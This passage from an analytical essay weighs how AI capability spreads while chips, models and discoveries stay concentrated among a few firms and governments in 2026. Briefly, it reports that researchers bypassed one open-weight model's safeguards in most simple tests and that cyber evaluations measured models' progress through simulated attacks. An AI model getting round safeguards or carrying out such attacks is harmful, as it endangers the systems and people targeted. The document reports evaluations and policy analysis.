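where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equally good one in August and releases it in September. The measured lag is five months, but the real one is 5 + 3 − 1 = 7.

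Leading AI developers now have strong reasons to delay releasing new models widely. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues explained in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that this restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. The head start lasted about five months, until Z.ai released a model with comparable skills. In simple tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the Z.ai model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

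Followers also delay releasing their models. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. Outsiders don't know how long developers hold back most models, so nobody can calculate the real lag between leaders and followers. This matters most for the argument that a leader will use its AI to build a better one, because the leader can do that with a model it never releases.

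### How many firms, and in which countries?

In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (October 2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which put Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Anthropic took the record in November with Fable 5.2.

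The number of firms at the frontier depends on how far behind the leader a firm can be and still count. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, so Google's and Moonshot's best models were both about three months behind in early December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A one-month limit includes only Anthropic and OpenAI, a hundred-day limit adds Google and Moonshot, and a six-month limit adds at least Amazon. These counts are rough because they combine two indices, but several developers were clearly within six months of the leader.

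Among countries, the frontier has been more concentrated. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by only three months over almost the same period, even though most of the best ones are now Chinese. This is partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the leading open-weight models until 2024, when Chinese models were further behind.

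China's lag then shrank on some measures. As late as spring 2026, US policymakers took comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). In July, Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one popular comparison of web programming. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's main index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026) and cost half as much to use.

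A government that cared mainly about cyberwar would have seen a much larger American lead in July than a company choosing a programming assistant. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best US models reached step 28.5. In another test, the US models took complete control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

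### Chips and customers

Computing capacity is distributed much less evenly than test scores. China has received about 10% of what chipmakers have delivered since 2022, a seventh of the American share. With c set to 1, Epoch AI's equation from earlier would give the United States about 50 times China's output if each country were a single owner. But several rival companies divide the American chips, and each trains its own models.

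A chip's location also doesn't show who owns or uses it. A data centre in Texas may belong to a cloud company, run a model made by another firm and serve customers in France. Epoch AI has found that frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI compute. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Google also competes with them. Location matters mainly for law, because a government can order the owner of a chip in its country to turn it off.

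The supply of new chips depends on even fewer companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, though Google designs its own with Broadcom. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three firms produce almost all the fast memory the chips need. Like Microsoft's operating system, these products are hard to replace, and governments can exploit that. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has persuaded the Netherlands to limit exports of chipmaking machines.

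Keeping this advantage requires a constant supply of new chips. Bogaart and colleagues reported that additions to the world's AI capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 60% (1 − 1/2.5) of all the capacity ever delivered arrived in the past year. A country that lost access to new chips would soon have a small share of the total, and one that gained access could catch up almost as fast.

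Consumers are also concentrated among a few suppliers. ChatGPT's share of the world market for AI assistants fell to 46.4% in late May 2026, by the estimate of the analytics company Sensor Tower, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. The three largest assistants alone give

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 3,030

US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. A score of 3,030 is equivalent to just over three firms sharing the market equally. The score is falling because the largest firm has been losing market share to the next two.

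Moonshot is close to the leaders in ability but far behind them in revenue. Anthropic earns many times as much as Moonshot, even though Claude had only about a tenth of the consumer market in May. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses.

Interconnects counted four substantial suppliers of closed models and described the market for open-weight models as far more crowded, but added that users have settled on very few of the open ones. It later predicted that open models will take over more repetitive work, while closed developers may gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback. If both predictions are right, open models could handle a growing share of AI use while most of the profit continues to go to closed ones.

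### Who can withhold a model or a discovery?

Frontier developers also decide what others may use, a power that market shares don't measure. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Millions of customers will have to wait for new models, though they had no part in the decision.

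Anthropic has much less control over the field. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, because other developers would carry on. The pause in releases will also distort the measured lags. If Anthropic stops releasing better models but keeps improving them in private, open-weight models will appear to catch up even if the real gap is growing.

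A stronger example of concentrated knowledge came a few days later, in early December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. Both told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

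Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US government briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a news site. For now, only two companies and a few governments know which codes are weak, so everyone else who relies on those codes, including other governments, has to act on a vague warning.

The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies didn't announce a pause in their joint statement, though they had restricted access to the findings. So the government learned of the weaknesses before the public and could influence what happened next, but it isn't clear that it could stop the research without new legal orders.

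Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that others can. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If open-weight models caught up in four to seven months, as AISI's estimate for hacking suggests, they would be able to make similar discoveries between April and July 2027. It could take longer, since the models that made the discoveries were more advanced than any on sale.

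The US government has more direct power over a developer that wants its business. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October.

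The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's main argument that relying on Anthropic's models was a security risk because Anthropic can influence how they behave. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional because it was retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

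The court accepted an argument about copying. If the Pentagon had its own copy of the weights, Anthropic could not change the model after delivery. Without one, the Pentagon can punish Anthropic or buy from a competitor, but it can't take Claude and use it as it likes. The designation harmed the government less because there were several other good suppliers.

Washington has little such power over Chinese developers. A new White House framework provides for voluntary cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (August 2026).

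### The predictions beside the facts

The table compares what each property would lead us to expect with the situation in late 2026.

| Property | Prediction | Level | Observation | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by the owner | The leader pulls away | Firms | Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but several rivals are within months | Investment on a huge scale; unreleased models may hide a larger lead |
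| Copying by rivals | Abilities spread quickly | Firms, states and individuals | Open-weight models follow within about two to ten months | Followers' own research; a few firms' choice to publish weights |
| Legibility | Owners and states rely more on AIs they can inspect | States | The Pentagon treats a supplier's influence over its model as a risk | A political dispute over how the military may use AI |
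| Modularity | Many suppliers, with power for owners of parts that are hard to replace | Firms | Many models to choose from; few makers of advanced chips | Export controls; the difficulty of manufacturing chips |
| Training cost | Few developers at the frontier | Firms and states | At least five firms within six months; 72% of new compute in the US | Export controls; access to capital; cheap electricity and land |

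Training cost predicts the distribution of compute better than the distribution of ability. Moonshot has a small fraction of Anthropic's income, yet its best model was about three months behind. Training costs may be a weaker barrier than they seem, or copying may help followers get around them. The lags alone can't distinguish these explanations, because Moonshot does its own research and, according to Anthropic, also distils Claude.

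China's small share of compute is also a poor test. American controls on chip sales to China began in 2022, the same year Epoch AI's delivery figures begin. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought far more chips. Their share therefore reflects American policy as much as the cost of training a model.

According to the owner-copying argument, a leader's advantage will grow as it puts more copies of its models to work on research. Public figures show no clear sign of this so far. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, but single releases move the lag by more than that. The prediction could still be true of models that Anthropic and OpenAI use only internally, and the weaknesses in cryptography found with those models show how much they can do.

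Legibility's effect on power has hardly been tested. Developers can't yet interpret their own models reliably, and no known treaty depends on anyone doing so. The Pentagon case shows only that a state may distrust an AI whose owner can change it. Better tools for inspecting models might have eased that distrust, but they would not have settled whether Anthropic could forbid some military uses.

### Does ability spread while control stays with a few?

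Much of this evidence fits the view that an ability one company has today will be available to almost anyone within a year, but the same few companies and governments will control most of the chips and always have the newest models. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could turn unreleased security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Small criminal groups can afford that, but unlike the owner of a large data centre, they can't afford to run a million copies of the model at once.

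Access can also be cheap. In its hacking tests, AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

There is evidence against both halves of this reading. The newest abilities don't always stay with a few American companies. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index than Google's best publicly available model, and Moonshot published the weights 12 days later. If followers can do this with so little compute, control of chips may give the leaders less power than their share of chips suggests. This comparison covers only released models, though, and the leaders may have had better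 ones in private.

Abilities may also be spreading more slowly than the headline lags imply. Open-weight models are eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, and the lag has been growing since early 2025. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the lag is larger still on real work, because closed developers have more varied data and more business customers. An index on which open-weight models look two months behind may therefore miss much of what firms pay for.

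Control may be even more concentrated than this reading suggests. Most of the chips are in the United States, whose government can restrict their export, learn of dangerous discoveries before the public does, and shut a leading developer out of military contracts. If it took charge of the main American developers, it would hold the power now divided among them. China's government has similar or greater power over Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai.

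The spread of ability also depends on a few companies choosing to publish their models' weights, and they could stop. If Moonshot and the other Chinese developers had published no weights, the best open-weight model in early December would have been Amazon's, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. If companies stopped publishing weights, people could still use the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind each month.
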